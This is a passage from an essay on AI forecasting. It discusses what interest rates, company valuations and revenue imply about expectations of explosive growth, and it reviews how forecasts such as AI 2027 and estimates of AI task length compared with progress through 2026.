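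Erdil and Besiroglu give explosive growth about even odds if AI can do nearly all human work. Someone could accept that estimate and still expect people to keep control of AI throughout. Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, consider both explosive growth and loss of control less likely. Someone who thinks AI is like electricity should expect little risk that it will act against people, but could still fear the power of whoever owns the supply.

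Median growth forecasts are a poor measure of any of this. If a forecaster adds a 10% chance of extinction to an otherwise unchanged forecast, the new median is the old 44th percentile, which is nearly the same growth rate. Inequality figures don't capture concentrated power well either. Under rapid progress, the economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed expected the richest tenth of American households to hold 80% of wealth by 2050. But wealth could become that unequal without a few people holding power, and a few people could control the best AI system before household wealth changed much.

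### What investors seem to expect

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023 that financial markets did not expect transformative AI soon. Halperin later worked on the survey of economists. Their argument starts from the reasons people save. Someone who expects to be ten times richer in a decade has little reason to put money aside now, and neither has someone who expects to be dead. Lenders in either position would demand a high rate of interest. The standard formula is

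$$r = \rho + \theta g,$$

where $r$ is the interest rate after inflation, $\rho$ is impatience, $g$ is the growth of consumption per person and $\theta$ measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. With $\rho$ at 1% and $\theta$ at 1, growth of 2% implies an interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% implies 31%. During 2025 the longest inflation-protected US government bonds paid about 2.5%.

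This shows that investors did not treat explosive growth as certain. It reveals much less about whether they thought it possible. Suppose they gave a probability $p$ to explosive growth or extinction starting soon. A 30-year bond is worth almost nothing to its owner in that case, so its price falls by about the fraction $p$ and its yield rises by

$$\frac{-\ln(1-p)}{30}.$$

At a 14% chance of rapid progress, the economists' average estimate, the yield rises by only half a percentage point, which government borrowing or a change in central-bank policy could easily hide. At 50%, it rises by 2.3 points, which would be hard to miss. So the bond market of 2025 is decent evidence against a widespread belief that a great change was more likely than not, but poor evidence against a belief that it had a one-in-seven chance.

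A commenter at Overcoming Bias made a similar argument from company valuations. OpenAI was then worth $300 billion, and the commenter guessed that all other private AI companies were worth perhaps $200 billion. The commenter concluded that investors expected AI to be a big deal, but nothing like an industrial revolution packed into ten years. The OpenAI figure is out of date, since Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in September 2026 that the company was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, nearly five times as much.

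Even $1.4 trillion is small compared with the profits explosive growth could bring. If world output, now a little over $100 trillion a year, grew by 30% annually for ten years, it would reach about $1,400 trillion. A company that kept 1% of that as profit would earn $14 trillion in the tenth year. Discounted at 30% a year, that profit alone would be worth about $1 trillion today, and later years would add more. Investors therefore seem to doubt that growth will be explosive, or that OpenAI will keep even 1% of world output as profit.

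The critics' best reply is the second doubt, that shareholders might not receive the gains. Investors could then believe in the explosion and still pay modest prices. Competition and free models could pass most of the gains to customers, and the owners of land or power stations could take much of the rest. Governments might tax or take over the companies, and shares would be worth nothing if humanity went extinct. Another reply is that investors may be slow to react. Specialists' forecast dates have moved by years within 2026, and most fund managers follow AI less closely than specialists do.

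Hanson doubts markets for the opposite reason. He counts four linked cycles of enthusiasm for automation and for shares since 1900. Earlier stock booms ended around 1929, 1973 and 2000, and he expects the present one to end the same way. If he is right, $1.4 trillion is too high. Sarma and colleagues treat investment in AI as a signal because investors are informed and lose money if they are wrong. Investment seems a fair signal of demand over the next few years, but a data centre that will be out of date in five years is a bet on those years, and its owner can profit without any explosion.

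Revenue is a more direct check. The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's annualised revenue grew about tenfold a year for several years, and expects the leading company's revenue to grow five- to sevenfold a year for now. At sixfold a year, a company with $50 billion of revenue would take in $1.8 trillion after two years, nearly 2% of world output. Unless growth slows soon, as the group expects, AI will become clearly visible in the national accounts.

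### How earlier forecasts turned out

*AI 2027* is the most detailed recent forecast with checkable dates, and critics often misquote it. Its forecasters have since explained that 2027 was the year they thought most likely for AI as good as the best human experts, and that their median dates were somewhat later.

Early checks favoured them. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), a forum post, found that reality was about a month behind the scenario's predictions for mid-2025, but noted that these were the easiest to verify. By August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that progress was running at about 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed.

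That average combines very different results. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that, in an earlier grading by the group, AI research had sped up by only 17% of what the scenario predicted. The overall score of 65% relied heavily on benchmark results and data-centre construction. According to a reply on the same page, revenue at the leading laboratories was 80% of the prediction at the time and later exceeded it. The scenario also overestimated how prominent AI would become in public opinion, and it predicted that China would consolidate its AI projects by mid-2026, which the group sees no sign of.

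The group's dates then swung within a single year:

- In January 2026 its new forecast put AI that codes on its own in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034 (Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*).
- In April, Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026)).
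- In November, after METR staff had reported on progress inside Anthropic, the group settled on 2027 for the intelligence explosion.

The dates are for different milestones, so the swing is smaller than it looks, but an official who had planned around any one date would have had to replan within months. Mowshowitz thinks the November revisions were mostly late, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for some time. He agrees with the direction of the revisions but puts the chance of an AI that fully automates AI research in 2027 at a little under half.

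Other forecasts underestimated progress. According to the headline of Croxton (2026), *‘I was seriously wrong’*, experts now think superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as next year. In the survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. On the forecasting site Metaculus, estimates tied to specific tests fell from about 50 years away to five.

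Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes a forecasting error about the longest jobs AI can finish half the time, measured by how long they would take a person. Its author had expected that, when a computer could easily check the results, AI would manage jobs about four times as long as on METR's standard tests. The true ratio was about 20, and possibly over 100. On randomly chosen work inside AI companies, however, AI managed jobs only a third to a half as long as on METR's tests. A forecast based only on the easily checked tasks would have badly misjudged the economic effect.

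Few forecasts of AI's economic effects can be checked yet. Sarma and colleagues say there are too few resolved forecasts to show which forecasters are well calibrated, meaning that events they give a 20% chance happen about a fifth of the time. Acemoglu's estimate runs to about 2034. Even then it will be hard to score, because he predicted a difference of 0.07 percentage points in annual productivity growth, and the official figure often changes by a percentage point between years.
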